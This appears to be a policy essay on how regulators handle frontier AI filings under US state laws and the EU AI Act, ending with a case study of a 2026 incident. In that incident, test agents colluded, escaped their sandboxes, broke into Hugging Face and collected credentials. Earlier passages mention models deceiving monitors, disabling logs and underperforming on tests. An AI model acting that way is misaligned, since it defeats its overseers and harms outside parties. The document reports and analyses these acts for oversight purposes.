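# How regulators should receive and review AI incident reports, evaluation results and safety cases

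## What do AI developers file, and with whom?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring the companies that train the most capable AI models to send documents about those models to a public authority. A *filing* is any such document, whether the company is legally required to send it or has only promised to. The *receiving authority* is the public body it goes to, which can be a financial regulator, an emergency-management office or a research institute with no power to compel companies.

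The companies that file are *frontier developers*. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the Californian act, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including fine-tuning. New York and Illinois later borrowed this definition. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The EU has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's code of practice that deals with such models. The independent experts who chaired its drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few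 years, so the number of filings may grow.

### Events, measurements and arguments

In an *incident report*, a developer tells an authority that an AI system has caused harm or has behaved in a way that the law makes reportable. A report of one event can refute a claim that such an event could never happen, but it can't show how often such events happen, because nobody has counted the times the system behaved well. Early reports often don't give the cause. An authority that receives no reports learns little, because there may have been no incidents or the developer may not have been looking for them. A related concern behind the EU code is that the relevant records are often scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company notices a serious incident.

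An *evaluation result* is the outcome of a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can't do once safeguards are in place. It holds for the conditions of the test, including the model version, the tools, the number of attempts, and the effort spent on getting the model to perform (called *elicitation*). A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can break into that network. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, since the testers may have prompted the model badly or given it too little time, or the model may have detected the test and underperformed, which the EU code counts as a form of deception. A result has *external validity* if it also tells us about behaviour outside the test. The code suggests that developers support external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one.

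*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular setting and manner of use. A safety case has four parts: the scope within which the argument holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. It starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Test results alone don't amount to a safety case, nor does a checklist of good practices, because neither explains why the information is sufficient.

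A safety case can't supply facts that its evidence lacks, but it can make weak evidence look stronger. Critics in other industries have complained that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues, who recount this criticism, concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

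A safety case is also different from a *safety framework*, which is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks across all its frontier models. A safety case covers one system. In it, the developer can rely on the framework, for example by arguing that the model stays below a capability threshold set there, but must then also justify the framework by explaining why a model below that threshold is safe enough to release.

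### A toy safety case

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model, M, to customers over the internet and to show that M cannot attack a computer network unaided. The numbers in this example are invented. The developer would use an *inability argument*, meaning it would argue that the system is safe because it isn't capable enough to do the harm even if it tries. Buhl and colleagues use the same kind of argument in their own sketch.

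The developer claims that M, as released and for the next twelve months, cannot take over a defended company network without human help, and offers four premises in support.

1. Every such attack includes a step in which the attacker moves from the first compromised machine to others. *Evidence:* a study of past attacks and interviews with security specialists.
2. The developer's test of that step is no harder than the real thing. *Evidence:* a comparison of the test network with real company networks, and the times that human professionals needed to complete the test.
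3. M failed the test in all of 200 attempts. *Evidence:* the evaluation report, the test scripts and the transcripts.
4. The failures show the limit of M's ability, and no tool or technique that customers could add within the year would change the result. *Evidence:* a log of what the testers tried, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of how much better tools would help M.

If all four premises are true, the claim roughly follows, but 200 failures don't prove that success is impossible. Let *p* be M's true chance of success on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 200 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 1.5%. So the test results are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries, and a customer who ran a thousand tries with such a model should expect about ten successes.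 An honest developer would therefore give a rate instead of writing "cannot".

The gap is wider for the risks that worry legislators. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a system poses unacceptable risk if it has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. Counting failed tests will not establish a probability that low. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the premises that connect the tests to the world, which in the toy case are premises 1, 2 and 4.

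A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument. One defeater for premise 4 is that the developer had trained M to refuse hacking requests, and most of the 200 "failures" were refusals, which a determined customer might get around. A reviewer who finds this doesn't also need to show that M is dangerous, because under the starting assumption the developer has to show that M is safe, and it has now failed to do so.

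The toy case also shows how the three kinds of document relate. The evaluation result is the evidence for premise 3, but doesn't establish the claim by itself. A single incident report would refute the claim, regardless of the test results, if it established that M had crossed a live network with no human help.

Inability arguments stop working as models improve. For more capable systems, Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue either that safeguards are effective or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. They add that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

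### Who files what, and by when

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes filings through a secure portal, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers there file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

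Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The 72-hour deadline in the table comes from the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), which describes the enacted law. The finer details come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate text of 19 May that could differ from the final wording.

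| Law | Who files | What | With whom | By when | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | AGORA |
| | Large frontier developers | Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | AGORA |
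| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident report | DIGIT | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | New York State Senate |
| | Large frontier developers | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | DIGIT | Every 3 months, or another schedule that the office agrees to | New York State Senate |
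| | Large frontier developers | Disclosure statement (identity, owners, contacts) | DIGIT | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state; renewal at least every 2 years | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident report | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Illinois Senate Republicans |
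| | Large frontier developers | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Emergency Management Agency | Every 3 months or another agreed schedule (May text) | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, through the code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Safety framework | AI Office | 5 business days after internal approval | European Commission |
| | The same | Model Report | AI Office | By release on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | European Commission |
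| | The same | Serious incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | First report in 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by severity; updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | European Commission |

In all three states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police, so the office in the table may not be the first public body to hear of it.

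The four European deadlines run from when the company learns of its model's involvement. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental-rights law. The deadlines apply even if the company only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. They bind only companies that have signed the voluntary code. The AI Act itself requires companies to report "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

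Reporting deadlines in New York and California run from different events. Suppose an engineer sees logs on 1 March that strongly suggest a model has deceived its monitors, and an internal inquiry confirms it on 12 March. In New York, the 72 hours can start when the engineer sees the logs, which would make the report due on 4 March. National Law Review (2026) concludes that a company shouldn't assume it can wait for final confirmation. In California, the 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, but the act doesn't define the word. If discovery means confirmation, the report is due on 27 March.

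The contents of the filings differ even more than the deadlines. A state incident report must include four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. The EU code lists nine. The first report must cover seven of them, including the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response, while the root cause and any related patterns of near misses can wait for a later report. The Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

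State offices receive few evaluation results. Under the state laws, a large developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments on its website when it releases a model. It files with the state only the summaries that cover internal use, which may well be short. The AI Office gets far more, because a Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks. The report must also explain how the developer ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more samples.

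None of the documents in the table is called a "safety case". The closest equivalent is the section of the Model Report in which the developer justifies in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, states its safety margins, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Oddly, a company that uses the 15-day extension must send this section at once, in the interim report, but may send the test results up to three weeks later, so the AI Office may receive the justification before the evidence for it.

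Some filings fall outside the table. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of "high-risk" AI systems report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. This separate category covers uses of AI rather than general models, and the European Commission (2025) treated the reporting as a distinct duty in its draft guidance. Only Illinois will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The state offices in California and New York may designate a federal reporting regime as a substitute for their own. A developer that used the substitute in New York would still have to send the state office copies of its incident reports, which California's act does not require.

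The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute can receive information from AI developers, but they have no duty to file with it, and anything they share is voluntary. The chairs of the EU drafting group remark that the institute "does not even have regulation to enforce".

The American entries in the table may not last. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The firm regards the New York and California laws as prime targets.

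### What counts as a reportable incident

California and New York define a *critical safety incident* in the same terms, and so did the May text in Illinois. It is any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or modification or exfiltration of them, if death or bodily injury results;
2. harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
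3. loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Two of the four depend on a further definition. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk, both foreseeable and material, that by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model its developer will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to property damage or loss above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

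- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretence) if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York adds that a fall in share value is not damage to property.

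The EU's term is *serious incident*. Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* reproduces it, covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
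- (c) a breach of duties that EU law imposes in order to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The two definitions cover different incidents. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, then on a plain reading no developer has to report the theft as a critical safety incident in California or New York, because the first item requires death or bodily injury. A signatory of the EU code has five days to report it, because the code treats exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Article 3(49) doesn't mention such breaches, though, and it is arguable which of its four outcomes would cover a harmless theft.

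Or suppose a user dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot that encouraged it. In Europe the incident is reportable, because the rules cover one that "indirectly leads to" a death. Under the state laws, it is hard to describe this as loss of control of a model, and one death is far below the threshold of 50.

A model might secretly disable the logs its developer uses to watch it, during ordinary work inside the company, and do no damage. That could well be reportable in the states under the fourth item if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. In Europe it looks like a *near miss* at most, which the code defines as a serious incident that could have materialised but did not. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, but they can oblige the company to update its Model Report. If a pattern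 of near misses is likely to be connected to a later serious incident, it belongs in the report of that incident.

### Keeping, reviewing, deciding

An authority that receives a filing can have one of three roles. It may only *keep* the document in case somebody needs it later. It may *review* the document, judging whether the contents are true, sufficient and convincing. Or it may *decide* on the document, so that an activity cannot go ahead until the authority has accepted the filing. Buhl and colleagues distinguish the developer who writes a safety case, the reviewer who examines it and the decision-maker who acts on it, and they note that a regulator is sometimes both reviewer and decision-maker.

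The same office can have different roles for different documents. California's Office of Emergency Services "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" those from the public. For the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, California's act requires the office to set up a confidential channel and restrict access to staff who need to know, but doesn't mention review. New York's act follows the same pattern. Neither act defines "review", which leaves open how closely the office must examine the reports.

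The rules less often give regulators a decision to make. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency", much narrower than the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. New York forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the act lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts for the statement, and nothing about the model's safety. Under the EU code, the developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk, applies them, and concludes whether to proceed. The AI Office receives the reasoning by the day of release. The code does leave the office to judge whether a company that wants extra time for its Model Report is acting in good faith.

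## What must an authority do when a filing arrives?

In California and New York, the state office that receives an incident report from a developer must read it and use it for an anonymised yearly summary. The office doesn't have to reply to the developer, investigate the incident, or judge whether the developer handled it well. The European Union requires more of its national authorities, which must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of a report. But that duty covers only high-risk AI systems, and probably won't apply to any before December 2027.

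The table lists the possible duties in the order an office would meet them. The California column is based on section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack. The New York column is based on an account of the RAISE Act by IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. The European column is based on Article 73 of the EU AI Act and the confidentiality rules in Article 78.

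| Duty | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | None | None | None |
| Read | Developers' incident reports; the public's are optional | The same | Not stated, but the authority can't act without reading |
| Protect | Restrict access to internal-use summaries | The same | Keep business secrets confidential, secure the data, delete it when no longer needed |
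| Pass on | Optional | Optional, but the office must consider telling the attorney general | Tell the Commission at once, and rights bodies where relevant |
| Publish | Anonymised yearly report to the legislature and governor | Similar, from 2028 | None in Article 73 |
| Act | None | None | "Appropriate measures" within seven days |

### Acknowledging and reading

Cal OES doesn't mention a receipt or a reply on its portal's web page. The portal may well generate a receipt automatically, but the act doesn't entitle the developer to one, which is a small but odd gap in a law that relies on deadlines. A dated receipt would settle any argument over whether a report arrived on time and let the office's superiors see how long it then went unread.

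The duty to read is firmer, but the act sets no deadline or standard for it. Suppose a developer reports, in four sentences, that one of its models switched off the monitoring of its own work for two days. An employee of the office reads the report, sees that nobody was hurt, and files it. On a plain reading of the act, the office has now reviewed it. The employee has no duty to ask how the model did this, whether the developer has fixed the weakness, or whether other developers use the same monitoring software. The developer doesn't have to volunteer the answers either. It "may" file an amended report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to, so those four sentences could be all the state ever learns about the incident.

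*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the Californian law as a way of producing evidence for later policy, which explains why the duty is so thin. An office that collects evidence doesn't need to judge each item. But it does need evidence detailed enough to learn from, and the act doesn't require it to seek missing details. The report counts the sorting of incident information among the choices that California still has to make, so the office could adopt stricter procedures than the act demands, but it could also drop them whenever it ran short of staff.

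### Protecting the filing

California's office must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to reports on the internal use of models to staff with "a specific need to know". New York's must take "all reasonable precautions", a slightly weaker standard. These reports probably get special treatment because they can describe unreleased models and the weak points in a company's controls. Neither act has a similar clause for incident reports, even though an account of how a model got past its monitors could be just as useful to an attacker.

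Article 78 of the EU's AI Act binds the European Commission, the national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the act. They must protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the act after this summer's amendments.

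The deletion rule could prevent authorities from comparing incidents over time. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* puts an early warning system first among the aims of incident reporting, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns. They can find these patterns only by comparing reports, which may arrive years apart. If an authority defines its purpose as "dealing with this incident", it will have to delete the report when it closes the case and won't be able to compare it with later ones. It would do better to name comparison with later incidents as a purpose from the start, and to keep only the parts of a report needed for that comparison.

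### Passing it on

Both states let their offices share incident reports with other parts of government, but California's law encourages caution while New York's encourages sharing. California allows the office or the state's attorney general to send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. In New York, the office may consider those risks but must consider sending the report to the attorney general where appropriate. These referrals matter for enforcement because New York's attorney general must learn of a violation before suing over it. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

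The two laws also allow different documents to be shared. New York's office may share incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk. California's law lists incident reports and reports from employees as documents that may be shared, but not the summaries. Given the strict access rule, a cautious California official would probably conclude that the office can't share them. If a summary described a model that could help its user attack power grids, the act wouldn't clearly allow the office to show it to the state's energy regulators.

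European law mostly replaces these choices with duties. A national authority must immediately tell the Commission about any serious incident. If the incident involves a breach of fundamental-rights law, the authority must also inform the public bodies that enforce that law. The draft guidance is much vaguer about what the Commission should then do, with only a single line about informing other authorities and an "Alert System".

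This summer's amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the reporting route for many of frontier developers' products. The AI Office now has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For high-risk systems in this group, the company reports a serious incident to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the national authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is situated. If such a system injures somebody in Poland and the company's representative is in Ireland, the amended text requires the AI Office to tell the Irish authority but not the Polish one, though it can still do so and presumably would.

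### Publishing

California's office must produce a yearly report from 1 January 2027, and New York's must start a year later. The reports contain anonymised and aggregated information, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's report must also include any changes to the act that the office recommends. The radio station WRFALP describes the New York document as a public report. But the act, as IRMI sets it out, names the governor and legislative leaders as the recipients and doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

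Both reports cover only the incidents that the office has reviewed. If the office falls behind, the summary omits the unread reports, and a reader can't tell whether there were few incidents or a backlog. It is also hard to keep developers anonymous in such a small industry. If only 5 to 15 companies file, as the drafters of the European code expected under their own rules, competitors may be able to identify the company from a sentence such as "a developer's coding model evaded its monitors in March". To prevent this, the office will be tempted to write something so general that nobody can learn from it.

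Both states exempt the incident reports from their public-records laws. Such an exemption generally lets an office refuse a request without forbidding it to release the reports.

There are two good arguments for secrecy. The first is that it encourages candour. The European Commission's *Recital 167* justifies the EU's confidentiality rule on the grounds that it supports "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Similarly, a company that expects publicity has a reason to decide that an event doesn't meet the legal definition of an incident. The second argument is that a detailed account of how a model got past a safeguard may help somebody repeat it. Commercial secrecy also has legal weight in Europe, where the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) refers to weighing investigative needs against "constitutionally protected commercial confidentiality".

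One argument for publication is that developers build similar models and monitor them in similar ways, and a company can't fix a weakness it hasn't heard of. Another is that outsiders have no other way to find out whether the office does its job. The second argument seems harder to answer because it calls for so little disclosure. An office could publish how many reports it received, how many it read, how long it took, and how often it asked a follow-up question. None of these figures would give away a trade secret. Neither state requires them, and neither act seems to rule them out. For descriptions of incidents, the case for secrecy is stronger than the case for publication at first, but it weakens once the developer has fixed the flaw.

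In the EU, when the AI Office opens formal proceedings over a system that it alone supervises, it must publish the decision that ends them, including the names of the parties and any penalties. But there is no public record of a report that never leads to proceedings.

### Acting within seven days

Article 73 requires the national authority to take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving a report of a serious incident. The measures come from Article 19 of the EU's general regulation on product safety checks. They can include recalling a product, withdrawing it from the market or prohibiting its sale, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

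The seven days are best read as a deadline for deciding whether to act. Article 19 covers products that present a serious risk, so an incident that reveals no continuing danger may require no measure. Article 73 seems to allow for this, since it requires authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident "whether or not they have taken action on it".

A week is short even as a deadline for deciding. A provider may send an incomplete first report to be on time, and has to investigate the cause only after that. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system misses a tumour and the patient dies. (The case is simplified, because devices under the EU's medical rules follow a narrower regime.) The provider reports the death on the tenth day and doesn't yet know whether the software or a badly calibrated scanner was at fault. The authority has until the seventeenth day to decide whether other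 hospitals may keep using the system, and may have to decide before anyone knows the cause.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act as a whole began to apply. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set the requirements for them, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the rules that the deal on the Omnibus would delay, which looks right in practice.

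Even after the new dates, the act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Many countries would have struggled to meet the original date anyway. In June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that will oversee the act, according to the news site Forkast.

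The Omnibus didn't delay the duties of companies with general-purpose models, as National Law Review points out, so frontier developers already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Article 55, which covers those reports, sets out the developer's duties and doesn't mention any response from the office. The AI Office therefore has no seven-day deadline for an incident that concerns a frontier model itself. Like its counterparts in California and New York, it can decide whether and how quickly to respond.

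### Cybersecurity law requires an answer

The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity places duties on both the organisation that reports an incident and the body that receives the report. Organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health must send an early warning within 24 hours of noticing a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that. Under Article 23(5), the recipient, which is either the competent authority or the national computer emergency team, must respond without undue delay, and where possible within 24 hours of the early warning. The response must include initial feedback and, if the organisation asks for it, advice on limiting the damage.

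The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to banks and other financial firms, imposes a lighter duty. Under its Article 22, the authority must acknowledge the first notification and each later report. It *may* also offer feedback or general guidance where feasible. The firm remains fully responsible for handling the incident, whatever the authority advises.

So far, AI law has put the burden of responding on companies. Under the draft guidance on Article 73, a provider that cooperates with an investigation should respond to the authority within 24 hours. The authority does not have to reply to the provider. The closest thing to a duty to reply applies between public bodies. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company that only the AI Office supervises, it can send the office a reasoned request to look into it. Within four months, the office must either say that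 it intends to use its powers or explain why it won't.

In cybersecurity, a computer emergency team can often help because it has seen the same malicious software at other organisations and knows how to remove it. But an emergency-management office in California is unlikely to know more than a frontier developer about why a model deceived its monitors. For now, the office could more usefully tell the developer whether it needs more information, whether it has told anyone else, and whether it has heard of anything similar.

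### What if the authority does nothing?

American courts are reluctant to make an agency enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injection, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume that they can't review a decision not to enforce, much as they leave it to a prosecutor whether to bring charges. The Court reasoned that an agency has to choose where to spend its resources and knows its own priorities better than a judge does. Courts can review the decision, however, if the statute tells the agency when to enforce.

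Judges can, however, order an agency to take a *discrete* action that the law *requires*. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups complained that a federal agency had failed to protect wild land in Utah from off-road vehicles. The Court held that judges can order only actions of this kind, and that a general duty to look after the land wasn't enough. Where the law requires an action but leaves the manner to the agency, a court can order the agency to act without telling it what to decide.

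Both cases interpret a federal statute that doesn't govern state offices. California and New York have their own procedures for suing officials who neglect a duty, and these draw a similar line between acts that the law commands and acts that it leaves to judgement. Applied to the AI laws, the line would probably fall like this:

- *The yearly report* is a discrete act with a date attached. If the office failed to produce it, a court could order it to.
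- *Reviewing a developer's incident report* is also compulsory, but has no date. A court could order the office to read a report that it had neglected for an unreasonable time, but couldn't tell it how hard to look.
- *Investigating, replying or warning others* is optional. A claimant would have nothing to enforce.

Before anyone can sue over an unread report, they have to know that it exists. The filings are exempt from public-records requests, and the yearly summary leaves out whatever the office hasn't read. Often only the developer and the office will know that a report is unread, and neither has much reason to sue. New York's act doesn't give a person harmed in the incident a right to sue the developer instead.

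In the EU, the remedy depends on who failed to act. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies. The claimant must first call on the Commission to act. If the Commission hasn't stated its position within two months, the claimant has another two months to go to court. But a clear refusal counts as a position and ends this kind of action, and EU judges have long declined to let private complainants force the Commission to use discretionary powers. Claims against a national authority go to that country's courts under its own rules. There the seven-day deadline would at least give a claimant a date to cite, although the word "appropriate" leaves the authority much discretion. The AI Board, on which the member states sit, may evaluate how incident reporting works, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes. An evaluation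 could expose a general failure to respond, but it wouldn't help a claimant whose case an authority had ignored.

### Should the law require a response?

The main objection to a duty to respond is that it would use scarce staff time on trivial filings. New York's new office announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to WRFALP, with more to follow. If officials must answer every filing by a fixed date, they may answer the easy ones on time and have no hours left for an important one. They may also send form letters, which would satisfy the law but give the developer no useful information.

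The strength of this objection depends on the type of filing. Developers' incident reports should be few, because the state definitions are so narrow. The Commission says the word "serious" in European law similarly filters out incidents that need no action from authorities. If 5 to 15 large developers each file an internal-use summary every quarter, an office would get 20 to 60 a year. Reading each one carefully and writing a short answer might take two working days, which is a rough guess. That makes 40 to 120 days a year, or about half of one person's working year at the upper end. Reports from the public have no such limit. A single viral chatbot conversation could bring in thousands, so the objection seems right for them.

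A developer might also treat a friendly reply as approval. After a second, similar incident, the developer could argue that the office had known about the first and raised no concern. DORA deals with this by keeping the firm responsible whatever feedback it receives, and an AI law could copy the rule.

A graded design therefore looks better. The office would acknowledge every filing, which software can do. For each incident report from a developer, it would also state within a fixed time whether it was closing the matter, asking for more information or passing the report on, with a sentence or two of reasons. For reports from the public, it would promise only a receipt. A court could also order the office to give reasons by a deadline, because that is a discrete, required act, unlike a bare duty to "review".

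## How should an incident report be triaged and followed up?

An office that promises developers a reasoned answer to every incident report needs a way of reaching one. The state acts leave the procedure to the office. A workable one has eight steps:

1. Record when the report arrived, when the event happened and when the developer learned of it.
2. Find out whether anyone is still at risk.
3. Rank the report by the severity of the event and the chance that it will happen again.
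4. Have the developer preserve its logs and the exact version of the model.
5. Question the developer.
6. Alert other authorities, and anyone with the same weakness.
7. Reach a finding on the cause.
8. Tell the developer what the finding is and what remains open.

Steps 2 and 4 belong to the first day, because harm spreads and logs disappear. The others can take weeks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

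In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of *agents* (copies of a model that work through many steps on their own) on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet, but hundreds of them found each other, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

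| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on Artifactory, OpenAI's internal server for software packages |
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet through the server; an internal team notices message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
| 4–8 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic; OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the messages, and resumes testing |
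| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials, run code on the company's servers and gain high-level access to several clusters |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its agents, which also take over one of its own research clusters |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, notifies Hugging Face and goes public |

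OpenAI then invited in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

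### Who is still at risk, and how urgent is it?

The office receiving an incident report should ask for the date of the first sign of the incident as well as the date on which the company understood it. If OpenAI had sent a state office a report on 21 July, and the office had recorded only that the company learned of the attack on 20 July, OpenAI would have looked prompt, even though somebody there had seen agents reach the internet almost two months earlier.

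In this case, a regulator that asked only the victim whether the danger was continuing would have been misled. Hugging Face found the intrusion and shut it down by itself, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but the agents carried on inside OpenAI until 19 July. A short report might also have left out other people who were affected. The agents had collected 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts, taken over an application that a customer of the cloud platform Modal was running, and used several flaws that the makers of the software didn't know about. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The regulator should ask about each of these separately, because fixing one doesn't fix the others.

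Ranking reports is harder, because the incident that did the most harm may not be the one most likely to lead to more. An office that ranks by harm alone would put the break-in well below a chatbot error that injured somebody. Suppose that in one report, a product injured a person, the developer has withdrawn it, and the chance of a repeat within the year is 2%. In another, nobody was hurt, but the same failure will probably happen ten times this year, with a 2% chance each time of injuring ten people. The expected number of further injuries is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 in the first case and 10 × 0.02 × 10 = 2 in the second, a hundred times as many. Real offices won't have such numbers, but they can usually tell whether a failure is rare and has been fixed, or is frequent and still unexplained.

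The July break-in was clearly a frequent and unexplained kind of incident. Agents had regained internet access within a day or two of the server being rebuilt. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue* describes how Anthropic went through more than 141,000 of its own records days after OpenAI's disclosure. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic announced its Claude models had left their test environments and got into three outside organisations. Meta also disclosed a breakout.

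### Securing the evidence

OpenAI erased the first message board when it repaired the server. This may not have been deliberate, since starting again with a clean machine is a normal way to fix a security flaw. A regulator therefore has to get a preservation request to the company before the repair, or at least ask what the repair has already removed.

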